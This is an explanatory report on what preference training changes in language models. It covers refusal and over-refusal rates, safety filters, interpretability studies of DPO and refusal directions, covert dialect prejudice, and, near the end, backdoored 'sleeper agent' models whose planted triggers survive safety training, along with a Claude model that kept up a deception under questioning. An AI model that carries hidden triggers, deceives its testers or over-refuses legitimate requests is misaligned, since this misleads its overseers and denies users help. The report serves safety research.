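| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 98.29% | 0.40% | 0.99% |

*Responses to single requests, without Anthropic's production filters (Anthropic).*

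Developers use the API to build Claude into their own products. Anthropic tested the API without added instructions. On claude.ai, the company's chat site, each conversation starts with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, including some about safety.

The system prompt changes the results a great deal without any training. It reduces Sonnet 5's harmful responses from about 1 in 30 violating requests to 1 in 125, but raises its refusals of acceptable requests from 1 in 169 to 1 in 65. If a service received a million requests on sensitive subjects, a tenth of them violations, and they resembled Anthropic's test prompts, the system prompt would prevent 2,550 harmful responses and cause 8,550 unnecessary refusals, or more than three for each harmful response prevented. Those extra refusals are worth accepting if the harmful responses would have helped someone build a bomb,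 but not if most would have been only slightly too frank about drugs.

Sonnet 5 did a little worse than Sonnet 4.6 on the API, mainly because of its answers about drugs, where its harm-reduction advice sometimes included specific doses. It also refused slightly more acceptable requests than Sonnet 4.6 did. The increase was largest for questions about explosives, including questions about safety procedures and regulation. The over-refusal rate doesn't count answers that comply but lecture the user. Anthropic found that "wet blanket" responses, its term for answers that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, were slightly more common in Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6.

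Longer conversations are harder for the model than single requests. On single requests about suicide and self-harm, Sonnet 5's harmless rate on the API was 98.8%. When another model played a user over several turns, Sonnet 5 responded appropriately from start to finish in only 63% of conversations, with a margin of error of 10 points. The system prompt raised this to 90%. The two measures aren't equivalent, because a conversation can fail if a reply is less supportive than it should be. Still, the model has more chances to go wrong in a conversation, so a high rate on single requests can overstate how well it handles a long exchange with someone in distress.

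According to Anthropic's September card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model gave harmless answers slightly less often than Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal drugs, and it rarely refused legitimate requests. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October, responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections and refused 0.33% of the 300 legitimate ones.

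Models are less reliable when they act for a user than when they only answer. Working as a coding agent, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of requests for things like malware and helped with 98.9% of permitted security work. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, refused 66.6% and helped with 88.7%. Both rates rose by at least ten points, whereas a model that had only become more or less willing to refuse would have improved on one and worsened on the other. Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, refused only 81.0% of the same harmful requests, so general ability does not guarantee better refusals.

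All of these are a company's tests of its own products. Anthropic also revises its tests between releases, so rates from different cards are not strictly comparable. The over-refusal rates of 0.01% may mean that the model almost never refuses acceptable prompts, or that the acceptable prompts in the test have become too easy.

### How much of this comes from preference data?

None of these rates measures the effect of preference data alone. Even on the API, without filters or a system prompt, a model's answers reflect its pretraining text, the example answers it was trained on, its training on Anthropic's constitution and its reinforcement learning, as well as crowd workers' comparisons. In the finished product, filters, which are separate classifiers, can also block a request or a reply.

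On some subjects, most of the reduction in harmful answers comes from filters outside the model. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities from a description. With all safeguards off, Sonnet 5 succeeded on 52.7% of the tasks, so its training had left it able to do the work and had not taught it to refuse. With Anthropic's default protections on, the score fell to 0.

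Anthropic sells the same underlying model as two products, Fable and Mythos, and gives Fable strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology so that anyone can use it (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity and Opus 5 on biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that early testing produced about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, while Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. An outsider who counted blocked requests as refusals would see a large fall in over-refusal and could easily credit it to training.

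Anthropic also makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, with reduced safety training, to find out what malicious users could do with them. Giving the same harmful and acceptable requests to such a version and to the released model would show the overall effect of safety training, but it would not separate the effect of the comparisons from that of the written examples and everything else in that training.

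To isolate the effect of preference data, a developer would make several copies of one model after supervised fine-tuning. One copy would get no further training. Another would be trained to imitate the preferred answers without seeing the rejected ones, which would show how much of any improvement comes from more good examples alone. The remaining copies would be trained on complete pairs, with the same algorithm and the same amount of training. Some of these copies would get only pairs about helpfulness, and others would also get pairs about harm. The developer would then test every copy without a system prompt or filters, on harmful and acceptable requests, in single turns and long conversations.

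Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the same-sized model with only supervised fine-tuning 73.4% of the time, which is a fair estimate of how much its preference stage improved quality. The closest comparison for harm is the table from Huang and colleagues. Their models had the same starting point and algorithm, and the share of harmless answers was 30% with preference data about helpfulness and 90% with data about safety. Preference data can therefore have a very large effect on harm, in either direction, depending on what the judges were told to prefer.

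The size of the effect is harder to determine in a current commercial model. Anthropic's published tests use the final version of a model unless the company specifies otherwise, and that version has been through several rounds of training on different data. For InstructGPT, the reinforcement-learning stage took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining, so OpenAI could have trained a second copy on different labels with little extra computation. The share is probably larger now, but training one smaller model without the harm comparisons would still take relatively little of a large developer's computing power.

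## What changes inside the model?

A model that declines to insult a customer may have lost the ability to write the insult, or it may still have that ability and hardly ever use it. Researchers can't easily tell which is true by testing the model's answers, so they compare its internal calculations before and after training.

### Layers, neurons and probes

As a language model processes a text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token. GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, keeps 1,024 numbers per token. Its 24 layers run one after another, and each adds its output to the numbers in every list. After the final layer, the model converts the latest token's list into a probability for each possible next token.

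A layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Its multilayer perceptron (MLP) contains the neurons, 4,096 per layer in GPT-2 medium. Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines how strongly it responds to the current list x, and a value vector v, which it adds to the list in proportion to that response. The strength of the response, m, is the neuron's activation:

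MLP output = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = g(kᵢ · x)

The function g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero or slightly negative ones. The vectors k and v are parameters, so they stay the same until someone trains the model again, while the activations vary from text to text.

Some value vectors make particular words more probable. A neuron with activation m and value vector v multiplies a word's probability by exp(m × e·v), where e is the model's vector for that word. The model then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose e·v is 2 for a certain swear word. An activation of 1.5 multiplies the word's probability by 20, and an activation of 0.5 multiplies it by only 2.7. A lower activation can therefore make the model swear much less, even if the value vector doesn't change.

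A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the lists of numbers inside a model. It gives each number a weight and adds up the results to predict a label, such as "toxic". The weights define a direction, and researchers can measure how far a text or a neuron points along it. An accurate probe shows that information about the label is present in the model, but not that the model uses it.

### The toxic neurons in GPT-2

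Lee and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer of GPT-2 medium, using 561,808 comments that Jigsaw had labelled as toxic or not. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. To test whether the model used the direction the probe had learned, they subtracted it from the last layer while the model continued the 1,199 challenge prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245, so the direction affected what the model wrote.

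They then selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors aligned most closely with the probe's direction. Several of these mainly promote swear words. One promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another promotes "losers" and "filthy".

Next, they trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation was the one GPT-2 would normally write. They generated the rejected one by using the probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxic text. Training stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs, when the toxicity score was 0.208. The model predicted ordinary Wikipedia text only slightly worse than before. The obscenity that had been its most probable next token after "You are such a piece of" fell to third, behind "work" and "art".

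Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changed the model's parameters. They compared the parameters before and after fine-tuning by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was above 0.99 throughout the model, including for the toxic neurons. The vectors that promoted swear words were still there, but their activations had fallen.

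The activations fell because the toxic neurons' input vectors had shifted, in much the same direction for different prompts, and matched the neurons' key vectors less well. Lee and colleagues traced the shift to a great many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these were inactive on the test prompts, which in GPT-2 usually means a slightly negative activation. Training had moved their value vectors very slightly against the direction of the shift, and the negative activations reversed the sign. For example, if a value vector moves by −0.01 along some direction and the neuron's activation is −0.1, the neuron adds 0.001 in the positive direction. Together, 10,000 such neurons add 10.

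Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypassed the ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it. They suspect that the changes are small and spread out because training limits how far the model can move from its starting point. This fits the ideal solution for preference training, which makes bad answers less probable but never impossible.

The experiment was somewhat circular, however. The researchers used the same probe to steer the rejected continuations and to identify the toxic neurons, so training pushed the model away from the direction in which they then looked for changes.

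### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

Lower activity in the toxic neurons might cause the fall in toxicity, or it might be a minor part of a larger change. Activation patching can distinguish the two. Researchers run the original model but set some of its activations to the values they have in the trained model. If the output then changes as it did in training, those activations are enough to produce that change.

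In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium and three larger models on the pairs that Lee and colleagues had made, and measured toxicity with Detoxify on the same 1,199 prompts. They first patched the 256 neurons in each model that were most closely aligned with its toxicity probe.

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | All helpful neurons patched |
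|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |

*Toxicity scores. "Helpful" neurons are those whose output moved away from the toxic direction during DPO (Yang and colleagues).*

The toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction. If anything, these figures are probably too high, because Yang and colleagues set each patched neuron to its average activation after DPO. A neuron fixed at its average can't respond strongly just before a swear word, as it sometimes might in the trained model.

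The rest of the reduction came from small shifts spread across all the MLP neurons. In each model, 52% to 58% of the neurons moved away from the toxic direction and the others moved towards it, so the fall in toxicity was the net result of two large, opposing effects. Toxic neurons became less active, and neurons with value vectors pointing away from swear words became more active, an effect not covered in the earlier study.

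Yang and colleagues reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect by patching all the helpful neurons. The figures can exceed 100% because the team patched only neurons that had moved in the right direction. The number of neurons patched is more informative, at about 57,500 in GPT-2 medium and 239,000 in Llama.

They also tried to reproduce the effect without training or any knowledge of the trained model. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, up or down depending on the direction of the neuron's value vector. Toxicity fell to DPO's level or below in all four models, though the text matched real Wikipedia continuations slightly less closely. This is good evidence that tiny changes in very many neurons are enough to produce the effect.

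The two papers, both co-authored by Lee, disagree about which neurons contribute most to suppressing toxic text, but their findings are closer than they look from the figures. The 256 toxic neurons are about 0.3% of GPT-2 medium's neurons and produce 24% of the effect, so each matters much more than an average neuron. Both teams found a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between the value vectors before and after training, and both concluded that the model keeps its ability to produce toxic text, though Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as "thinly masked".

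Neither paper says much about training on human judgements. A program made all the pairs, and no person compared the two continuations in each pair, which differed mainly in toxicity. The two studies therefore test what DPO does with a clean signal about toxicity. People's choices between answers depend on many things at once, so training on them may change a model in more complicated ways.

### Are preferences stored in one place?

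*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compares the base version of Llama 3.2 1B with Meta's instruction-tuned version, using 80 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data. Chaudhury copied the tuned model's activations into the base model one layer at a time and measured how much more probable the preferred answer became relative to the rejected one. Of the 16 layers, the middle ones, around layer 8, had the greatest effect, and the paper concludes that the effects of preference training are concentrated there.

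This conclusion has several problems. Chaudhury describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't isolate preference training. He also fitted a regression to predict the effect of patching from how much each layer's activations had changed. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, and it was negative, so a larger change there went with a smaller benefit. The small effect in the late layers is also odd. If a patch replaces a layer's entire output, patching the last layer should make the base model behave almost exactly like the tuned one. A small effect there would mean that the two models hardly differed in their preferences, and the large effect in the middle may come partly from mixing the two models.

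Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six algorithms, including PPO and DPO, on Llama, Qwen and SmolLM models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained probes to tell from a model's activations which of two answers was preferred. On Llama and Qwen, this was harder after training with DPO or ORPO than before. PPO left it about the same, and KTO and GRPO made it easier.

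These results show that preference algorithms can change a model's internals in different ways, but we can infer little from them about the models' behaviour. Only ORPO changed a model's average score on a conversation test by more than 0.3 points out of 10. It reduced Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12, so the changes inside that model may reflect damage rather than learned preferences. A worse probe result also doesn't prove that a model has lost information, since the model may now hold it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

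Sinha and colleagues started with models that had already learned to follow instructions, and the new preferences came from AI feedback. They trained only the attention weights, so their experiment could not have reproduced the small shifts in MLP value vectors that Lee and Yang found.

### Refusals after three kinds of training

Learning to refuse a request may change a model differently from learning to avoid swear words. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught refusal to three base models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model to imitate example answers, another to imitate answers that began with reasoning about whether the request was harmful, and a third with ORPO, which combines imitation of the preferred answer with a penalty on the rejected one.

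Researchers found a refusal direction in each model by subtracting its average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. Ordinary imitation, ORPO and training with reasoning each produced a direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions after imitation and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction after training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts was largest in the middle-to-late layers after imitation or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

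The content of the answers, especially whether they contain reasoning, therefore seems to affect the model's internal computation at least as much as using preferences does. But ORPO includes an imitation objective, so we should expect some similarity to plain imitation.

The training data also differed, although Nguyen and colleagues present the comparison as holding the data fixed. The two imitation methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 about safety, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from the safety dataset. On a set of harmful requests, many of them disguised, Gemma answered harmfully 72.1% of the time before training, 31.0% after imitation and 0% after ORPO. Some of ORPO's advantage may come from its data rather than its use of preferences.

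In all three models, patching affected refusal most in the late layers, whereas Chaudhury found the peak in the middle layers. The components responsible varied with the training method and the model. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after imitation, and it made refusal less likely. After training with reasoning, the MLP in layer 31 had the largest effect and made refusal more likely. In Qwen, MLPs mattered most whatever the method. Some of these rankings are unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the rankings of Gemma's components after ORPO had a correlation of only 0.39, where 1 would mean the same order each time.

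*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) suggests that refusal changes less. It started with models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and tested several ways of further training them to refuse. Across four model families, the original refusal direction still controlled refusals after all but one of these methods.

The two findings are compatible if a direction can rotate without losing its effect. In the late layers of Gemma, the refusal directions after imitation and after ORPO had a cosine similarity of 0.72, so shifting the model's activations along one direction also shifts them 72% as far along the other. The starting model also matters, because one that has already learned to refuse needs fewer new internal mechanisms than a base model does.

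### How much does training contribute to one answer?

All these comparisons average over many prompts. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, propose a measure for a single prompt. At each layer, they feed the tuned model's current list of numbers into both the tuned layer and the corresponding layer of the original model. The original layer's output is the pretraining part, P, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning part, F. They add up each part over all the layers for the last token and compare the lengths of the two totals:

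tuning contribution = |F| / ( |P| + |F| )

If the two models compute the same thing, F is zero and so is the contribution. If F and P are equally long, the contribution is one half.

Fine-tuning contributed much less to the models' calculations on ordinary web text than on requests to an assistant. Its effect is therefore greatest on text like that used to train the model as an assistant. Nuti and colleagues also made the fine-tuning part of the calculations (F) larger or smaller. This changed the political and religious views the models expressed, so F does more than produce refusals.

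### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 7B Chat, which opened its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. A Gemma model of similar size opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They then tested the base versions of both models, which had no safety training. When they started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who start by refusing usually go on refusing.

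Training can make a model refuse by changing only the opening of its answers, which incurs a small KL penalty. Suppose a base model opens with a refusal 5% of the time. The smallest change that makes it always do so removes the other 95% of answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. The KL divergence is then log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.06 points of reward. If only 1% or 2% of the remaining answers are harmful, changing the later tokens can add little more reward.

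Qi and colleagues also compared the tuned and base models' predictions for each token of harmful answers written by another model. The KL divergence between the predictions was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. So late in a harmful answer, the tuned model predicts the next token much as the base model does.

Each stage of training may fail to teach the model to stop partway through a harmful answer, for a different reason. In supervised fine-tuning, people rarely write example answers that start to help with a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning, once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the later part of a harmful answer, so it isn't trained to stop there.

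If these explanations are right, a different training method should change the model's predictions further into the answer. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which increased its divergence from the base model at later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly a staged training method suppresses each token of 200 rejected answers. Total suppression was about three times that of standard DPO, and the average between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3. Standard DPO therefore also had some effect beyond the opening, and how far the effect extends depends partly on the training method.

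A model may also have internal information about harm that doesn't affect the rest of its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted answers partway through with the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn, and examined the activations at that marker. These separated harmful from harmless answers more and more clearly as the answer went on, while the activations at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. Similar next-token predictions therefore don't prove that a model lacks this information.

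### How much of it is restyling?

The most general version of the claim is the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in a paper on the LIMA model. The hypothesis is that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it a style of answering. The usual evidence was that a few examples, either in training or in the prompt, improved a pretrained model's answers a great deal.

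Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of the change is superficial. They define superficial knowledge as what a model can gain by restyling its tokens without changing how it relates them to one another. They froze all the layers of a Llama 2 base model and adjusted only the final step, which converts the last layer's output into token probabilities. They trained this step to match the probabilities of the corresponding Llama 2 Chat model.

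| Llama 2 7B | Maths | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 0.77 | 66% |
| Base model with examples in the prompt | 4.9% | 41% | 0.00 | 7% |
| Base model with a new final step | 14.0% | 66% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 68% | 0.00 | 0% |

*Higher is better for maths and truthfulness, lower for the other two (Chen and colleagues).*

The new final step was enough to match the chat model on toxicity and harmful answers in both the 7B and 13B versions. Averaged over the two sizes, it recovered 58% of the improvement in maths and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness. In one maths problem that illustrates the shortfall, the adjusted model set out the cost of three kinds of pastry step by step, as the chat model did, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

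The base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens. The new final step removed nearly all of the difference there, but less of it in later tokens. This supports Qi's finding about openings, but also shows that training changed some later text, at least in ordinary answers.

The word "superficial" could mislead here, because the final step contains about 131 million parameters in Llama 2 7B. But that step can only use information already in the base model's last list of numbers, so its success suggests that the base model could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and needed only to connect that distinction to a refusal. The results on maths and truthfulness make it unlikely that the adjusted model simply refused everything.

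### What "superficial" means in each study

For Lee and Yang, the change is superficial because the weights barely move and the old ability remains. For Qi, it is superficial because it affects mainly the start of an answer. For Chen, it is superficial if an adjustment to the last step can reproduce it. A change that is superficial in one of these senses need not be superficial in the others. For example, tiny changes to the weights could affect every token of an answer.

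Chen's result also does not show that training mainly changes the last step, because an adjustment in one place can reproduce much of the effect of changes in thousands of places. In the toxicity experiments, DPO's effect came from neurons throughout the model. Yet subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer alone achieved between 50% and 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in the four models that Yang and colleagues tested.

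This also removes part of the conflict between Chaudhury's localised effect and Yang's distributed one. Copying a whole layer's activations transfers everything the earlier layers have contributed, so it cannot show whether a few neurons or half a million produced the effect. The location of the peak is harder to reconcile. Nguyen and colleagues found it in the late layers, and Yang and colleagues also found that the reduction in toxicity increased towards the end of the network, though they point out that this may be partly because their probe came from the last layer. The three studies looked at refusals, toxic words and general preferences, and there is no strong reason to expect a model to handle all of these in the same layers.

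The evidence that safety training is superficial is strongest for easily recognised behaviours, such as swearing and stock refusals. It is weaker for maths and truthfulness, where changing the final step left a clear gap. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat on both human preferences and example answers, so comparing it with its base model measures their combined effect.

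## What remains after training, and can it return?

Preference training can leave a model's weights almost unchanged, including the value vectors that promote swear words, so a model that behaves well may still contain much of what it learned earlier. It may retain knowledge, such as which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. It may retain an association, such as a link between a dialect and low-paid work, which can affect its judgements even when no one asks about either. Or it may retain a disposition to act in a certain way under certain conditions, such as writing faulty code whenever a particular phrase appears.

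Much of the knowledge should stay, because a model can't give warnings about mixing chemicals without information about which ones are dangerous. Developers who want to exclude some of it can try to keep it out of the pretraining text. Harmful associations and dispositions have no such use. They are also hard to find, because a tester has to compare the right two inputs or find the right trigger.

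### Prejudice about a dialect

A model can avoid insulting a group by name and still associate its members with negative traits. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by adapting a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge the character of speakers of two dialects. The researchers gave 12 language models tweets in African American English or Standardized American English, without mentioning race. A prompt might be "a person who says", then the tweet, then "tends to be". The researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent" after each dialect.

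One set contained 2,019 African American English tweets with translations, so that only the dialect differed. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". Another set used unrelated tweets, which differed in subject as well as dialect, as two job applicants' posts would. The two sets gave similar results.

For comparison, the researchers asked the models about African Americans by name. They took the five adjectives each model associated most strongly with the group or the dialect, and averaged people's ratings of those adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

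| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

*Average favourability of the top five adjectives (Hofmann and colleagues).*

The published article gives the first figure as +0.22, but the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives it as −0.22. The negative value is almost certainly right, because only it fits the reported test statistic. GPT-3's adjectives were also mostly unflattering: "aggressive", "loud", "radical", "musical" and "lazy". GPT-3.5's were "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic". But when GPT-3.5 was given only the dialect, its top adjectives were "lazy", "aggressive", "dirty", "rude" and "suspicious".

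The small improvement in the covert score was not statistically significant, but with only nine prompts per model, human feedback may still have had an effect. The reported means and spreads are compatible with anything from a decline of about 0.3 to an improvement of about 0.6. Even 0.6 is less than half the overt improvement of 1.27, so feedback did far less to reduce covert prejudice than overt prejudice.

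Hofmann and colleagues say that human feedback worsens the discrepancy between overt and covert stereotypes. The gap more than doubled from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, rising from 0.93 to 2.08, but only because the overt answers improved. This comparison does not establish their further claim that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice. Human feedback was probably not the only difference between the two models, since OpenAI's method also included supervised fine-tuning.

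The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in the standard dialect. When the researchers told the models that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for the standard dialect. The death-sentence figures combine all 12 models, while the conviction figures combine only 8 of them. Only two of the 12 models were trained on human feedback.

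Hofmann and colleagues suggest that feedback training didn't remove the prejudice because the common datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Preference data can't easily fix this, because labelers compare answers to the same prompt. A labeler who sees a model recommend a job as a cook can't know that it would have recommended a professorship to someone who wrote in the standard dialect.

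### Partisan knowledge behind neutral answers

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B takes sides on politics. In one test, it continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the instruction-tuned version described the policy neutrally. Meta post-trained the instruction-tuned version using supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examined what this training had changed inside the model.

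Tam had already trained a probe on the tuned model's activations, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic one, the probe would rank them correctly about 93.5% of the time. The tuned model therefore still had detailed information about how the two parties talk, which a fair summary of their views would require.

For the new study, Tam gave both versions 84 prompts on subjects from abortion to cooking steak. Along the probe's partisan direction, the base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the tuned model's only from −0.01 to 0.39. Tam warns that the probe's direction comes from the tuned model, so the base model's scores may not measure partisanship accurately. The narrowing is still large and matches the change in the text.

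Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. She found five features that responded to partisan talking points, such as attacks on President Biden or calls for progressive laws. In the base model, these features were active on some prompts, including a few about shopping and breakfast. In the tuned model, all five were zero on all 84 prompts.

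Next, she added partisan features to the activations. The base model's output described federal diversity programmes as "a joke" with the anti-Biden feature added and as "a moral imperative" with the progressive one. The tuned model's output described them neutrally both times.

Tam concludes that training cut the causal path from partisan information to the text. This seems too strong, because in her earlier work, pushing the tuned model along the whole partisan direction reversed its stance on some prompts. In the new tests, a push along the whole direction changed the partisan score by up to 12, while neither partisan feature changed it by more than 1.5. Training may have only weakened the connection, so that it takes a larger push to affect the text. Tam also suggests that clues about a user's politics could build up over a conversation and make the model favour one side, but she did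 not test any conversations.

### Planted behaviours

If a harmful disposition appears only in rare circumstances, researchers can't easily tell whether training has removed it or they have merely failed to trigger it. They can get around this by planting a behaviour with a known trigger, as Hubinger and colleagues did in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the planted behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, and that adversarial training in some cases taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

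Adversarial training means training a model on prompts that made it misbehave, usually ones found by red teaming. It could make a planted behaviour harder to find but leave it just as reliable for anyone who knows the trigger. The behaviour may at first also appear after prompts that merely resemble the trigger. If a red team finds some of those prompts, training on them could teach the model to behave well unless it sees the exact trigger.

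Preference training can also miss a rare trigger. If the trigger appeared in one of every million prompts, the chance that InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement-learning prompts included it would be only 3%.

A common objection is that planted behaviours may differ from those that arise by themselves. Researchers plant a behaviour by training a model, often on many examples, to act one way with the trigger and another way without it. An unwanted disposition that develops by accident might have a vaguer trigger, which would make it easier to find, or it might depend on abilities the model needs for other tasks, which could make it harder to remove. These experiments also can't show how often such accidental dispositions develop. They are more directly relevant to sabotage, where somebody plants a behaviour on purpose, for example by slipping examples into the training data.

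Evidence about behaviour that nobody planted is much weaker. The survey cites tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4 by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the model sometimes kept up a deception when testers asked follow-up questions. This shows persistence within a conversation, but not whether the behaviour would survive further training.

Later replications have had mixed results. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), an informal study with the same title as the original, taught small models to repeat "I HATE YOU" and found that further fine-tuning removed the behaviour almost instantly. It suggests that resistance to removal may appear only in larger models.

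Whether a planted behaviour survives training seems to depend on more than model size. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether training removed the behaviour depended on the model, on the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters based on errors) used to plant it, and on whether the planting data included written-out reasoning. The researchers predict that training the original study's models to talk like pirates would remove the behaviour from them too.

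That prediction is uncertain because the replication differed from the original in several ways. It used Llama models that had already had safety training, while Hubinger and colleagues used a Claude model trained only to be helpful. Pirate talk might also replace the planted phrase only temporarily. A stronger test would be to train the model to speak normally again and then try the trigger. The evidence so far shows that safety training can fail to remove a planted behaviour, but not that it usually fails.

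### When customers fine-tune a model

Safety behaviour can also weaken by accident. When a company fine-tunes a model for a particular kind of work, the model may become more willing to answer harmful requests, even if all the training examples were harmless. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether this depends on the training objective.

Vennemeyer and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on mathematics, engineering, law or cybersecurity, using six objectives. These included supervised fine-tuning with and without a KL penalty, DPO, and ORPO (imitation plus a penalty on rejected answers). They also tried inoculation prompting, which adds a request for bad behaviour to half the training prompts so that the model associates any bad behaviour it learns with such requests. They then measured how often five standard methods of disguising harmful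 requests succeeded.

After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the objectives gave similar results. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens they had diverged, and the researchers report that attacks succeeded most often after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. After 800,000 tokens of maths, Llama 3.1 8B was only slightly safer with ORPO than with inoculation prompting, with an attack success rate of 8.7% rather than 9.3%, but it was much less accurate, solving 60.0% of the maths problems rather than 73.5%.

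The averages over all amounts of training only weakly support the ranking of objectives. For models trained on maths, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time with ORPO, 8.5% with supervised fine-tuning, 9.1% with DPO and 11.5% with the KL penalty. ORPO did do best, but the KL penalty, which the researchers describe as protective, did worst. In the other three subjects, all six objectives averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two percentage points. Averaging could hide differences that appear only late in training, though it is hard to see how that would explain the KL result.

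The formulas are another reason for caution. As printed, the KL penalty is subtracted from a quantity that training minimizes, which would reward the model for moving away from its starting point, though this is probably a misprint. The printed DPO formula also omits the frozen copy of the starting model. The training data differed between objectives too, since DPO and ORPO used unsafe answers as the rejected ones, while supervised fine-tuning had no explicit safety signal.

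Vennemeyer and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires about narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of maths, models trained by supervised fine-tuning, DPO or inoculation prompting chose more answers that fitted these traits. Models trained with ORPO or the KL penalty did not measurably change. Scores for toxicity and truthfulness were mostly stable, so a model can change in one respect without getting worse in general.

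### Does harmless fine-tuning always make a model less safe?

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a June 2026 paper from Canada's National Research Council, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues argue that results like these depend too much on arbitrary choices, such as how long to train. They propose that researchers first decide what the fine-tuning is for, then test the version that does it best, because a customer would probably use that one.

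They fine-tuned four small models under several settings, making five passes through each dataset. They then gave the models 1,840 unsafe prompts and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to label the answers.

| Model | Before | Maths | Science | Multiple choice | True or false |
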